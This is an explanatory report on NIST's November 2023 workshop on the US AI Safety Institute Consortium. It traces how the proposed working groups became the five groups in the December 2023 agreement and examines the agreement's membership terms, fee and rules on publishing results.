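# NIST's November 2023 Workshop on the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

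## What was the November 2023 workshop, and why did NIST hold it?

On 17 November 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a half-day public workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), at the Department of Commerce in Washington and online. Two weeks earlier, NIST had announced an AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities, non-profits and government agencies that would work with it to measure AI systems and write guidance for them. At the workshop, NIST staff presented its plan for the consortium and asked for feedback.

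NIST listed three aims on the event's web page, *A USAISI Workshop* (2023). It wanted to define what the community needed from working groups, the teams in which members would work together on particular subjects. It also wanted to understand how to take advantage of data, models and compute (the processing power needed to build and test AI systems), and to lay the foundation for the forms of collaboration that an "open, transparent approach" would permit.

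The agenda, also titled NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023), runs from 9:00 to 12:30. Four officials had the first fifty minutes, including audience questions: Don Graves, the deputy secretary of commerce; Laurie Locascio, NIST's director; Elham Tabassi, its chief AI adviser; and Jake Taylor, its senior adviser for critical and emerging technologies. A forty-minute panel of outside experts followed. After a break, NIST staff led two 45-minute discussions, one on the working groups and one on resources, and Tabassi and Taylor closed with ten minutes on next steps. The schedule left participants at most ninety minutes of the three and a half hours to give their views, minus any time staff spent on slides.

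NIST was cautious in saying how it would use those views. In the bulletin that opened registration, NIST (2023) said the conversations would "help inform" the activities of the consortium and related efforts. With this wording, the agency committed to listening but left open what, if anything, would change as a result.

### NIST and the problem of measuring AI

NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce, and it does not regulate AI. In *AI Innovation Lab*, Tabassi (2024) told the agency's outside advisers that NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure things reliably. For AI, this means measuring a system's abilities, its risks and its effects on the people who use it.

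The agency's best-known work on AI before the workshop was the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. An organisation that follows the guide has to judge how risky its system is, and for that it needs tests whose results others can trust and compare. The framework lacked such tests, so NIST published a roadmap of further work along with it. NIST acknowledged in its notice inviting organisations to join the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), that putting the framework to use would take specific improvements in "our ability to evaluate and validate AI systems". Three months later, Locascio told the advisory committee more bluntly that the field lacked an adequate scientific basis, practical tools, technical standards and test methods for evaluating AI systems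 for safety, security and bias, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 14, 2024 Webinar Meeting* (2024). The workshop's publicity had called these shortcomings "measurement gaps".

NIST had already tried working on such problems in public. In June 2023 it set up a Generative AI Public Working Group on systems that produce text, images and other material. The group, which first met in July, was to write a "profile", a version of the AI RMF fitted to generative AI, covering governance, the provenance of digital content, checks before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, October 24, 2023 Webinar Meeting* (2023) indicates that the group was on course to produce draft guidelines by the end of the year. NIST's workload then grew sharply on October 30.

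### From the executive order to the workshop

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which the government published two days later as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). (It remained in force until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it.) The order gave tasks to many agencies. Locascio (2024), in *NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT)*, sorted NIST's share into three groups:

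- **Guidance.** NIST had to write on generative AI and on dual-use foundation models, the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. It also had to cover red-teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm), the origin and authenticity of synthetic content (material that AI makes or alters), and differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published data reveal about any one person.
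- **Evaluation and testing.** The agency had to provide environments for testing what AI systems can do, including things that could cause harm.
- **Engagement and standards.** This group took in international work on AI standards, minimum practices for managing risk, and contact with companies that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules.

NIST had little time. *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists a 270-day deadline for NIST's guidelines and best practices. Tabassi's slides give the date as 26 July 2024. The workshop began 18 days into that period. Other items were due between June 2024 and January 2025.

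Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST would run, on 1 November in Britain, where the government was hosting an international summit on AI safety. In a speech quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, she promised that the institute would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". The Department of Commerce (2023) described its role more exactly. The institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models, and would "facilitate the development of standards" for safety, security and testing. It would also develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to test for emerging risks, and coordinate with similar bodies abroad, including Britain's own AI Safety Institute. NIST's bulletin described the guidelines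 that the agency was to produce under the order as a voluntary resource.

The consortium notice appeared in the Federal Register on 2 November. In a press release the same day, NIST (2023) called the consortium "a core element" of the new institute and gave the date of the workshop, which it described as an event for people who wanted to learn more about the consortium and join the conversation about AI safety. A newsletter from NIST (2023) also gave the date, though registration had not yet opened. The event page went up on 7 November. By 10 November the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates standards work in the United States, had reported the terms in *NIST Releases Video on Recent Executive Order* (2023). NIST asked each organisation to send no more than two people to Washington, and in-person registration closed on 15 November, about a week after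 the event page went up. Registration to attend online stayed open until the day of the workshop.

NIST held the workshop after it had begun inviting letters of interest, the short applications in which organisations described what they could contribute, and before 4 December, the earliest date the notice gave for the consortium's work to begin. The workshop was therefore a recruiting event as well as a consultation, and Taylor urged the audience in one slide to send in their letters. NIST had also already published a list of the work it expected the consortium to do, so participants were commenting on an existing outline.

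### Three pillars, and the need for partners

The institute was barely two weeks old, and the people who presented it were NIST staff with other jobs. (Locascio introduced its own leadership team to the advisory committee only in February 2024.) What the audience saw was a design. In the slides for the morning, Tabassi and Taylor (2023), in *A USAISI Workshop*, divided the institute into three "pillars":

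| Pillar | Goal | Examples on the slide |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Drive work and oversee research collaboration with partners | Working groups, scientific collaborations, shared guidance, draft standards |
| Implementation | Guide the use of scientific findings, tests and risk management frameworks | Metrics, testbeds, evaluations and red-teaming, risk profiles for particular uses |
| Research | Improve the science of AI safety | Fundamental research, technical building blocks, guidance on authenticating content |

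The three parts overlap more than the table suggests. Guidance appears under both the consortium and research, and testbeds (controlled set-ups for trying out a system) appear under implementation, although Taylor also gave "AI testbeds and test environments" as a reason for having a consortium. The slide does show that in November 2023 NIST presented the outside partners as one of the institute's three main parts. By February 2024 Locascio was showing a different set of three, with "engagement and operations" in place of the consortium. She still called the consortium an important part of the institute, so the change may have been made only to simplify the chart.

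NIST's most practical reason for wanting partners was to get help meeting the requirements of the executive order. In the notice, the agency wrote that it sought to use the consortium's "additional resources and capabilities" for this purpose. It asked prospective members for expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure and even meeting space. NIST had many new tasks and little time, and the companies that had built the most capable models held much of what a tester would need. The advisory committee discussed the strain on staff in February.

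A second reason is that NIST could not require the industry to adopt its voluntary guidelines, so it had good cause to involve the people who were supposed to use them. According to the February minutes, Locascio said that a separate request for public comments, which NIST issued in December 2023, was critical because everything NIST was developing was voluntary. The same reasoning applies to the consortium, if anything more strongly, because members would help write the guidance rather than just comment on drafts.

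Taylor also pointed to consortia that NIST already ran in biotechnology. His slides presented four of them as partnerships on "pre-competitive" problems, meaning problems that rival firms share and can work on together before they compete over products. One, Genome in a Bottle, provides authoritative descriptions of benchmark human genomes. Another works on the measurements and standards that people need before they can rely on rapid tests for microbes. The model is appealing because every laboratory benefits from a shared standard of measurement and would gain little from owning it. It is less certain how well the model suits AI, because a reference genome doesn't change once someone has characterised it, whereas the systems that the new consortium hoped to measure were changing from month to month. Taylor seems to have had this in mind when he said in the press release that NIST wanted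 the institute to be "highly interactive because the technology is emerging so quickly".

### What Graves and Locascio said

NIST published two of the opening speeches "as prepared", so the wording on the day may have differed. Attributing the first to Graves and the second to Locascio is an inference from the order of speakers on the agenda and the content of the speeches. The first speaker welcomes the audience to the Commerce building and describes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's travels in the third person, as her deputy would. The second speaks for NIST throughout.

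In the first speech, as NIST (2023) published it, Graves described the administration's approach as a combination of "ambitious voluntary measures", including commitments at home and abroad, and "sophisticated standards and evaluation capabilities". Leading American AI companies had made voluntary commitments on safety and security at the White House in July 2023, and the G7 group of large economies had announced a code of conduct for AI in the week of the executive order. Graves did not explain how the voluntary measures and the standards fit together, but the connection is probably that outsiders can't judge a company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities until there is some agreement on what a proper test is. On that reading, the consortium was meant to provide the means of checking promises that the government had chosen not to turn into law.

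Graves also described the workshop as part of a diplomatic effort. Raimondo had attended the British summit at the start of the month and was in San Francisco that week for a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, where she had discussed a common direction on AI policy with foreign officials. Graves promised that the consortium's work would be open and transparent and a "hub for partnership" in building a new measurement science. He called the morning the foundation for a long collaboration.

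Locascio's speech, which NIST published as *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*, dealt more with how knowledge about safety is developed. She began with NIST's usual method, which is to work with industry and society to learn the state of practice, develop the measurement science, and then build standards together. She cited the AI RMF as evidence that the method worked and said many people in the room had contributed to it. She asked attendees for their time, "data, models, challenges and learnings".

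She then said that no research group or company had a hidden solution: "No one organization knows the 'answer.'" Even if somebody did find the solution, she added, it could not stay secret, because in her view people come to trust a technology through open knowledge of what makes it safe. The first claim supports pooling expertise, even privately, but only the second requires the members to publish.

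That second claim is harder to live up to, and NIST was more guarded in its own slides, where it said the consortium would take an open and transparent approach "where possible". The qualification is understandable, because NIST was asking companies to bring models and data that they might have strong commercial reasons to protect, and a detailed account of how to make a model do harm could help someone misuse it. How much members had to share would depend on the agreement they signed.

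### The panel and the audience

Tabassi moderated the panel, "the Path to Safe and Trustworthy AI", which the event page describes as a discussion of measurement gaps and of how risk management could help to make AI safe and trustworthy. She had led the development of the AI RMF. Her three guests were:

- Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit organisation that works on civil rights and technology;
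- Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, which Farhadi described in a statement to a US Senate forum as one of the world's largest non-profit AI research institutes, founded in 2014;
- Ramayya Krishnan, dean of the Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy at Carnegie Mellon University.

Krishnan already had a connection to NIST. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk* identifies him as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president and for which NIST acts as secretariat. None of the three panelists came from a commercial AI developer. The companies whose models NIST most wanted to measure could speak only from the floor or online.

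No recording, transcript or press account of the session has come to light, so the panellists' remarks and the audience's questions are unknown. The views the panellists expressed elsewhere are a poor guide to what they said in forty minutes that morning.

There is also no attendance figure. The prepared text of Locascio's speech describes the turnout as "amazing", but that is weak evidence of how many people came. NIST told its advisory committee that 600 people participated in a January 2024 workshop on secure software, but the only number available for the 17 November workshop is the limit of two people per organisation attending in person. That limit suggests NIST expected more demand than the auditorium could hold.

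## What work was proposed for the consortium, and did the workshop's input change it?

On 2 November 2023, NIST published a notice inviting organisations to join the consortium and listing nine tasks for which it would be responsible. At the workshop on 17 November, NIST staff showed a list of eight tasks and proposed four working groups. On 15 December, NIST posted the agreement that members would sign, which provided for five working groups, including three of the four proposed at the workshop.

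### The nine tasks

The first and broadest task in the notice was for members to develop guidelines, tools, methods and best practices that would help industry standards for safe, secure and trustworthy AI evolve. One example would be a common procedure for checking a model before release.

Three tasks concerned testing. NIST wanted guidance and benchmarks for identifying what AI systems can do, especially abilities that could cause harm. (A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to score and compare systems, such as practice networks for a model to try to break into.) It also wanted members to develop testing environments and make sure they were available. Such an environment might be a sealed-off copy of a company's software in which an AI system can make mistakes without hurting anyone. The third task covered both methods and skills for red-teaming and privacy-preserving machine learning,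 which means training a model on data such as hospital records without exposing any one patient.

Another task was to find approaches to secure development for generative AI, such as checking that nobody has tampered with the training data, with special attention to dual-use foundation models. A further task was to develop guidance and tools for authenticating digital content, such as a hidden watermark that lets a newspaper tell whether a photograph came from an AI system.

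The remaining three tasks were about people and organisations:

- Members were to set criteria for the skills that people who work with AI need, such as what an auditor should know before testing a bank's lending system.
- They were to explore "the intersection of society and technology", including how people make sense of AI in different settings. A study of when nurses overrule an automated warning would fit here.
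- They were to write guidance on how "AI actors", the firms and people who build, adapt, deploy or use a system, depend on one another. If one company adapts another's model, for example, somebody has to decide which of them tests what.

In the slides for Taylor's talk, NIST cut the nine tasks to eight, under the heading "What can we do together?" The broad first task was dropped from the list but appeared later in the deck as something NIST expected the working groups to produce. NIST also removed two sub-points from the task on secure development. They covered testing environments and privacy-preserving machine learning, which also appeared elsewhere in the notice, and guidance on managing "the safety, security, and trustworthiness of models", which did not. The rest of the list was almost unchanged. These look like edits to fit a slide, and NIST made them before anyone in the audience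 had spoken.

### From four groups to five

The slides for the working-group discussion name Kamie Roberts, who managed NIST's programme for the executive order, and Reva Schwartz, a research scientist who led NIST's work on bias in AI. According to the slides, the groups would give members a place to share information, do joint research, and evaluate test systems and prototypes. No single group was dedicated to testing environments, which may be because NIST listed them among the outputs of the groups as a whole.

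| Proposed on 17 November | Sub-points on the slide | In the agreement of 15 December |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Risks and capabilities | Risk management for generative AI, now with the work on the AI RMF |
| Synthetic content | Authentication, detection and labelling; deep fakes | Synthetic content |
| Evaluating AI capabilities | Red-teaming and other testing methods; testing before deployment and monitoring after it | Capability evaluations, and a separate group on red-teaming |
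| Society and technology | Standards; putting the AI RMF into practice | No such group |
| No such group | | Safety and security |

Red-teaming had been one item under evaluation, but in December it became its own group. The two activities overlap, but a capability evaluation typically measures how well a system does on chosen tasks, while a red team looks for failures. NIST had listed them as separate tasks in the notice, so the agreement restored an earlier division.

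The new group on safety and security similarly filled a gap. Secure development was one of the eight tasks on Taylor's slide, but none of the four groups shown after the break had an obvious place for it. The new group's title also resembles the phrase about the safety and security of models that NIST had cut from the slide.

The work on the AI RMF moved from the society and technology group to the generative AI group, whose title gained the words "risk management". That title covers only generative AI, whereas the AI RMF is a guide for all kinds of AI. The society and technology group then disappeared.

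Workforce skills, how people make sense of AI, and the links between AI actors had no evident place in the five groups. The four groups shown at the workshop on the morning of 17 November already made no mention of workforce skills or the links between AI actors, so the audience's feedback cannot have removed them. Graves had named workforce skills as part of the consortium's work in the opening speech earlier that morning, as published by NIST (2023).

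Only the study of how people deal with AI had a group that seemed to be named after it, but that group's two sub-points were standards and putting the AI RMF into practice, not research on how people understand AI. The loss of the group may therefore have mattered less than its title suggests.

Members could still have taken up these subjects elsewhere. Someone evaluating a medical AI system, for example, may well have to look at what doctors do with its advice. But NIST had asked in the notice for expertise in workforce skills, economic analysis, psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and attitudes) and "socio-technical" methods, which study a technology together with the people and institutions around it. An organisation offering these had no obvious group to join among the five.

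### What participants may have said

Participants could influence the plan mainly through the discussions of working groups and resources. In the agenda, NIST promised to invite feedback on the working groups. The published slides end with the four groups and contain nothing for the session on resources. NIST's event page, which was last updated four days before NIST posted the agreement, records that attendees took part in group discussions but not what they said. Without a recording or an attendee's account, there is no direct way to test whether the discussions changed anything.

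Comments at the workshop could have led to the two new groups, but that possibility is weak evidence that they did, because NIST's own staff could have seen the need for both groups without help. An attendee who had seen security on Taylor's slide could have asked, an hour later, which group would handle it. A red-teaming specialist could have said that the work was too large to be a sub-point.

The next best evidence is what interested organisations published around that time. The closest in date is *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), a December recommendation from the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), whose members included the panellist Ramayya Krishnan. NAIAC asked the institute to work on red-teaming, authentication of AI-generated content, and ways for many kinds of organisation to adopt the AI RMF. It also asked for socio-technical research, a framework for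 auditing AI, and a "safe harbor" or test bed where companies could share information about things that had gone wrong.

The five groups only partly matched the committee's recommendations. Red-teaming and content authentication each fell within a group, but NIST had planned work on both before the workshop. NIST dropped the one group that seemed closest to socio-technical research, which the committee had recommended before. The committee was writing about the whole institute and did not comment on how to divide the consortium.

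The committee's advice on resources was more pointed. It wanted the institute to have full-time researchers, enough computing power and "hard funding", and it noted that Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its own institute. It valued consortium members' voluntary work, but argued that "sensitive and mission critical efforts" should not depend on them alone. That worry is reasonable, since a government agency was looking to outsiders for models, data and infrastructure. It is not known whether anyone raised it in the session on resources.

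The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), whose Miranda Bogen sat on the workshop panel, argued in *Comments to NIST* (2024) that managing the risks of generative AI should be part of general AI governance, and that those risks are not a distinct set needing separate frameworks. NIST had already given risk management for generative AI its own group. CDT joined the consortium in January and sent these comments in February, so they can't have shaped the groups. If Bogen or others made the same point in November, NIST did not follow it, at least in the groups' titles.

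A month later 21 organisations, including some consortium members, signed CDT's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), which named Bogen as one of two contacts. They feared that new and speculative dangers would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased medical advice and wrongful denials of benefits. They asked NIST to apply a socio-technical approach to "the whole of its risk management and safety toolkit". The letter shows that people close to the consortium cared about the subject that had lost its working group. It is weaker evidence that they objected to losing the group, because they did not mention the working groups, and an approach meant to apply to everything arguably doesn't need a group of its own.

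### A formal consultation that came too late

On 21 December 2023, six days after the agreement, NIST (2023) published a request for information about its work under the executive order. It accepted replies of up to 25 pages until 2 February 2024 and warned that every submission would become part of the public record. The comments may have affected the guidance NIST later wrote, but they came too late to affect the choice of the five groups.

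The request still shows how NIST was sorting its work in the same month. Its first part covers generative AI risk management, AI evaluation and red-teaming, and its second covers synthetic content. These are four of the five subjects in the agreement, and NIST tied each to a numbered section of the order. The third part covers global technical standards, which gave NIST another way to pursue the standards work that had been a sub-point under society and technology.

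The request also covers the three tasks without a group, broken into smaller questions. NIST asked what professions and skills organisations need to govern generative AI, and which roles developers, deployers and end users should play in managing its risks. It also asked how to measure AI's effect on the performance of teams of people and machines, and how to assess the risks when one developer refines another's model. NIST was evidently still interested in these questions and had included them in its work on generative AI and evaluation, which suggests that the five groups could have done the same.

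### The executive order as a template

The other explanation for the change is that NIST reorganised the groups around what the executive order required of it. The order has a clause matching each of the five group titles. Its deadlines are counted from 30 October 2023.

| Group in the agreement | Closest clause | What the clause required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | A companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 270 days |
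| Synthetic content | 4.5(a) | A report on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content, among other subjects | 240 days |
| Capability evaluations | 4.1(a)(i)(C) | An initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities | 270 days |
| Red-teaming | 4.1(a)(ii) | Guidelines that enable developers to carry out red-teaming tests | 270 days |
| Safety and security | 4.1(a)(ii)(A) | Guidelines on the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models | 270 days |

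The match accounts for both additions. Evaluation and red-teaming are in different clauses of the order, so a list that followed its structure would separate them. The clause on dual-use foundation models is the most likely source of the fifth title because it contains the words "safety, security, and trustworthiness". Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 10.1 gave NIST no separate assignment to set skills criteria for the AI workforce, study how people make sense of AI, or map the links between AI actors. These three tasks probably came from the other source that NIST cited in the notice, its roadmap for the AI RMF, which had no legal deadline. NIST had to deliver most of its guidance under the order by late July 2024, so it had a strong reason to organise its volunteers around the items that were due.

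Two requirements have no group of their own. Clause 4.1(a)(i)(B) required a guide to secure software development for generative AI, and clause 4.1(a)(ii)(B) required NIST to help make testing environments available. The first could belong under safety and security, and the second under evaluation.

The order also does little to explain why NIST dropped the society and technology group, since it could be read as supporting both of the group's sub-points. Section 10.1(b)(iv) called for minimum risk-management practices, drawn partly from the AI RMF, for federal agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights or safety. Section 10.1(d)(i) required NIST to develop guidelines, tools and practices to help agencies follow them, which is one way of putting the AI RMF into practice. Section 11(b) called for a plan to promote standards abroad. NIST could therefore have kept the group without straying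 from its instructions, although the order gave no reason to treat society and technology as a single subject.

Later descriptions support the link with the order. In its bulletin announcing the consortium's launch, NIST (2024) said that members would contribute to "priority actions" in the order and then named the subjects of all five groups. In slides from June 2024, Tabassi wrote that the groups "sustain, scale, and implement E.O. elements". *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), from Krishnan's university, Carnegie Mellon, likewise describes the consortium's subcommittees as responsible for helping NIST carry out tasks in the order. All three accounts date from after the agreement, so they are better evidence of what the groups were for than of how NIST chose them.

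The same five areas appear in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024), a report on a meeting that December. NIST announced a new set of six task groups only in 2026.

The order predicts which groups appeared much better than feedback does. If feedback had been the main influence, one might expect at least one new group with no counterpart in the order, but there isn't one. This is not decisive, because participants who wanted to help NIST meet its deadlines could have asked for exactly these groups.

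The executive order explains the timing of the change less well. Its text did not change between 17 November and 15 December, and NIST already had it when it proposed four groups, so something else must have prompted the revision. Participants may have pointed out the gaps, or staff may have reread the clauses while drafting the agreement. NIST may also have learned what kinds of expertise it would have from the letters of interest then arriving. The sequence of events fits all of these explanations, and NIST might have made the same changes without any comments from workshop participants.

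Outside views may have shaped the plan before the workshop. Taylor's slide introducing the working groups described the consortium's approach as "driven from experiences with the Generative AI Public Working Group", which NIST had set up in June. That group's work on content provenance and pre-deployment checks closely resembles work assigned to the four groups that NIST proposed in November. Its volunteers may have influenced the consortium's first outline more than the workshop audience influenced the revision.

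## How could organisations join, and on what terms would they work together?

To join the consortium, an organisation sent NIST a letter of interest and, if NIST accepted it, signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Federal laboratories use these contracts for joint research with outside partners. The laboratories may contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but not money. According to NIST's slides for Taylor's talk, every member would sign the same CRADA, and the first activities would run through the working groups.

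A single contract for all members was practical. NIST could hardly have negotiated separate terms with hundreds of organisations in the weeks before it hoped to start work, and members with different contracts would have struggled to know what they could share with one another. A single contract also prevented a large company from bargaining for better terms than a small charity. However, an organisation that disliked a clause presumably had to accept it or stay out.

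### The earlier groups behind the plan

The Generative AI Public Working Group, which Taylor's slide cited as a model, was much looser than the consortium. To join, volunteers only had to fill in an online form by 9 July 2023. They would work in a shared online workspace and could choose whether to help write the group's guidance. NIST did not explain on the slide what it had learned from the group. One likely lesson is that people will comment on drafts without a contract, but companies will want one before they share models or data.

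The biotechnology consortia dealt with physical samples and measurements as well as documents. One of them, Genome in a Bottle, grew out of meetings in 2011 and 2012. Machines that read DNA make mistakes, and a laboratory can't count them without a sample whose correct reading is known. The consortium has therefore characterised the genomes of seven people in great detail. A laboratory can obtain a sample of one of these genomes, sequence it and compare the result with the published benchmark.

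The consortium is also unusually open. According to NIST, it welcomes new participants and holds public workshops, typically once a year. It publishes slides and summaries from the workshops, and data from most of its sequencing methods are public without an embargo.

The other biotechnology consortia on Taylor's slide were closer to what NIST planned for AI. One deals with flow cytometry, a technique for measuring large numbers of individual cells, which doctors use to check some cell therapies. NIST set it up with a notice, *Flow Cytometry Standards Consortium* (2020), in which it required every participant to sign a CRADA on the same terms and said that no proprietary information would be shared. It also listed three measurement needs identified at workshops it had already held with the US Food and Drug Administration and a scientific society. For AI, NIST published the list of tasks before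 holding the workshop.

Members of a consortium on genome editing got access to its tools before the public did, as NIST told prospective members, and had representation on the steering committee that planned its research. The AI agreement also included steering committees and a period of members-only access, so NIST seems to have borrowed more from this kind of consortium than from Genome in a Bottle.

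### Applying to join

In its notice of 2 November 2023, NIST opened the consortium to any interested organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. A letter of interest had to give an address and a contact, and then state:

1. the role the organisation would play;
2. the specific expertise it would bring;
3. the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use.

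Applicants could send their letters by web form, email or post. NIST told them to leave out proprietary information because it would not treat the letters as confidential. A company could therefore offer access to a model in its letter, but had to wait for the contract to explain how the model worked.

NIST was less clear about the deadline. In the notice it said it would accept letters "on an ongoing basis", but in its press release of the same day it asked for them by 2 December, 15 days after the workshop. It eventually accepted letters until 15 January 2024.

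NIST did not post the agreement until 15 December, almost two weeks after the original deadline, so the extension gave organisations a month to read it and apply. The workshop slides had linked only to an "illustrative example", a CRADA from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Organisations that applied promptly might not have seen the terms they would later be asked to sign, although a letter of interest did not commit them to signing.

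NIST said it would choose among complete letters "first come, first served", but it also planned to begin only once it had enough letters to cover "all the necessary components and capabilities". These rules could conflict. If the first hundred letters had all come from experts in red-teaming, NIST would have needed to search later letters for someone who understood workforce skills. Selecting strictly by order of arrival would also have favoured organisations with staff who read the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. NIST does not seem to have explained publicly how it applied the rule.

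NIST received more than 600 letters from applicants between 2 November 2023 and 15 January 2024. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) misprints the first date as "November 2, 2024", but Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, gives the correct dates. Crouse also reported that NIST had chosen about 200 members, or roughly one for every three letters. NIST had not necessarily rejected the other 400, because it told organisations that had already applied that they were still eligible and would hear whether it had selected or declined them.

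Each organisation that NIST selected then had to sign the CRADA. NIST could, at its discretion, offer a separate agreement to bodies that the law barred from signing one. NIST did not name these bodies, but it may have had public agencies in mind. An organisation could not demand the separate agreement just because it disliked the standard terms. In February 2024 the law firm Mintz noted in *Commerce Department Launches Cross-Sector Consortium on AI Safety* that NIST had left open the possibility of admitting organisations after work began.

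### What members agreed to

The agreement of December 2023 ran to January 2029. Each member paid $1,000 a year and received no money from NIST. Members were assigned to the five working groups, and steering committees helped direct the work. NIST kept the final authority, so on paper a bloc of companies could not outvote it. The consortium was therefore a NIST research programme with outside partners rather than an association run by its members.

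The agreement protected proprietary information, which NIST needed to do if it wanted companies to bring unreleased models or private data. Its flow cytometry consortium had not needed this protection because it ruled out such exchanges. Inventions from the joint work, however, went into the public domain, where anyone could use them without paying, so a company could not patent a testing method that the group had developed and charge its rivals for using it.

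The agreement also excluded national-security testing of specific models. Members might develop ways to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, for example, but they would not run that test on a particular company's model through the consortium. The exclusion makes sense because the results could be dangerous to share with some 200 organisations, many of them competitors. It also meant that the government would not use the consortium to decide whether a given model was a threat. The institute arranged testing separately, and by September 2024 it had agreements with leading AI companies to test their newest models before and after release, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

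### An example: a small non-profit

Suppose a charity with six employees studies how well chatbots answer medical questions. It signs the agreement on 29 January 2024 and joins the working group on capability evaluations.

A member that stays for the full five-year term would pay $1,000 a year, or $5,000 in all. Its staff time is likely to cost much more. A researcher who spends half a day a week on the consortium would give it 26 working days a year, or about 130 over five years, and NIST pays for none of them. A large AI company would pay the same fee as a small organisation but could spare the researcher far more easily.

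Suppose that in early 2025 the charity, two companies and a university devise a better way to test medical advice. They have a simulated patient reveal symptoms gradually and record whether the chatbot asks the right questions, rather than scoring single answers. When they try it on several models, it catches errors that older tests miss.

The charity can share these results with the other members straight away, but it can't put them on its own website. Under the agreement, results stay among the members until NIST publishes them together, after a 30-day review of its draft. If the review began on 1 June, the public could see the findings on 1 July at the earliest. NIST might also need months before the review to collect the results of several projects and write them up. The wait could matter more than the fee to a charity that depends on publications to attract donors.

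The method goes into the public domain. Neither the charity nor the two companies can sell licences for it, and a hospital that never joined the consortium can use it for free. These terms are probably good for an organisation that wants better tests more than income from them.

If the charity brought material it already had, however, such as a private set of patient cases, it could ask for the protection that the agreement gave to proprietary information. It would have good reason to, because developers can train a model on published test questions, and the model's score is then a poor guide to how it would handle new ones. An evaluation with a public method may therefore still need to keep some of its questions secret.

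Members could still criticise NIST in public despite the restriction on results, as CDT did in its comments and letter of early 2024. NIST became stricter about publicity in 2026. According to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, an amended agreement allows members to describe the consortium publicly only in wording that NIST has set.

### Was the work "open and transparent"?

NIST promised in the November notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and it repeated the phrase in its answers to applicants. Locascio, in the workshop speech as NIST published it, had ruled out secrecy altogether. The publication clause is hard to reconcile with the plainest reading of these statements, because an outsider could not follow the experiments as members ran them, check early results or point out a mistake before NIST had settled on its conclusions.

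The promise of openness better describes who could apply and what the consortium would produce than the work in between. Any organisation with something to contribute could send a letter, NIST posted the contract publicly, and the inventions were free for all to use. The wording on Taylor's slide, openness "where possible", was closer to the terms than the notice or Locascio's speech.

There are decent reasons for delaying publication. Companies may be more willing to admit that a model has failed a test if they have time to fix the fault before the public hears of it. Early results are often wrong, and people take findings published under NIST's name seriously. Joint publication also prevents one member from rushing out results that make its own product look good.

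But a 30-day review would have met most of these concerns without requiring members to wait for NIST to publish everyone's results together. That requirement let NIST control the timing, so useful findings could go unpublished for a long time if the agency was short of staff or its priorities changed. Genome in a Bottle shows that a NIST consortium can release most of its data without an embargo, although a DNA sequence from a consenting donor is much less sensitive than a list of ways to make a commercial model misbehave.

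### Objections to the fee, secrecy and industry's weight

There is no known objection to the $1,000 fee from the time. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* mentioned it in February 2024 but reported no complaints. The fee was low by NIST's standards. NIST's original notice for its genome editing consortium required participants to contribute at least $20,000 a year in money or in kind, and NIST (2024) raised this to $25,000 from 2026. The flow cytometry consortium also charged at least $25,000, or 25 times the AI consortium's fee. The non-profits that joined the AI consortium included the World Privacy Forum, a public-interest research group, which announced its membership in February 2024.

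The fee was too small to pay for much. Two hundred members would bring in $200,000 a year, 2% of the $10 million that a bipartisan group of senators wanted Congress to give the institute. Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led work on AI ethics at Twitter, told VentureBeat that the executive order had left NIST with an "unfunded mandate". On this view, any problem with the fee was that NIST had little other money for the work.

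Critics complained about the AI Safety Institute's transparency, but not about the publication clause in the consortium agreement. In mid-December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised NIST for a lack of openness about research grants it was planning for the institute, VentureBeat reported. Academics and non-profits at the Institute for Advanced Study's session in September 2024 asked for more clarity about the AI Safety Institute's mission, and for evaluation reports explaining how a model reached its results. The publication clause may have escaped criticism because few people outside the member organisations had read the agreement closely, and those inside had already accepted it.

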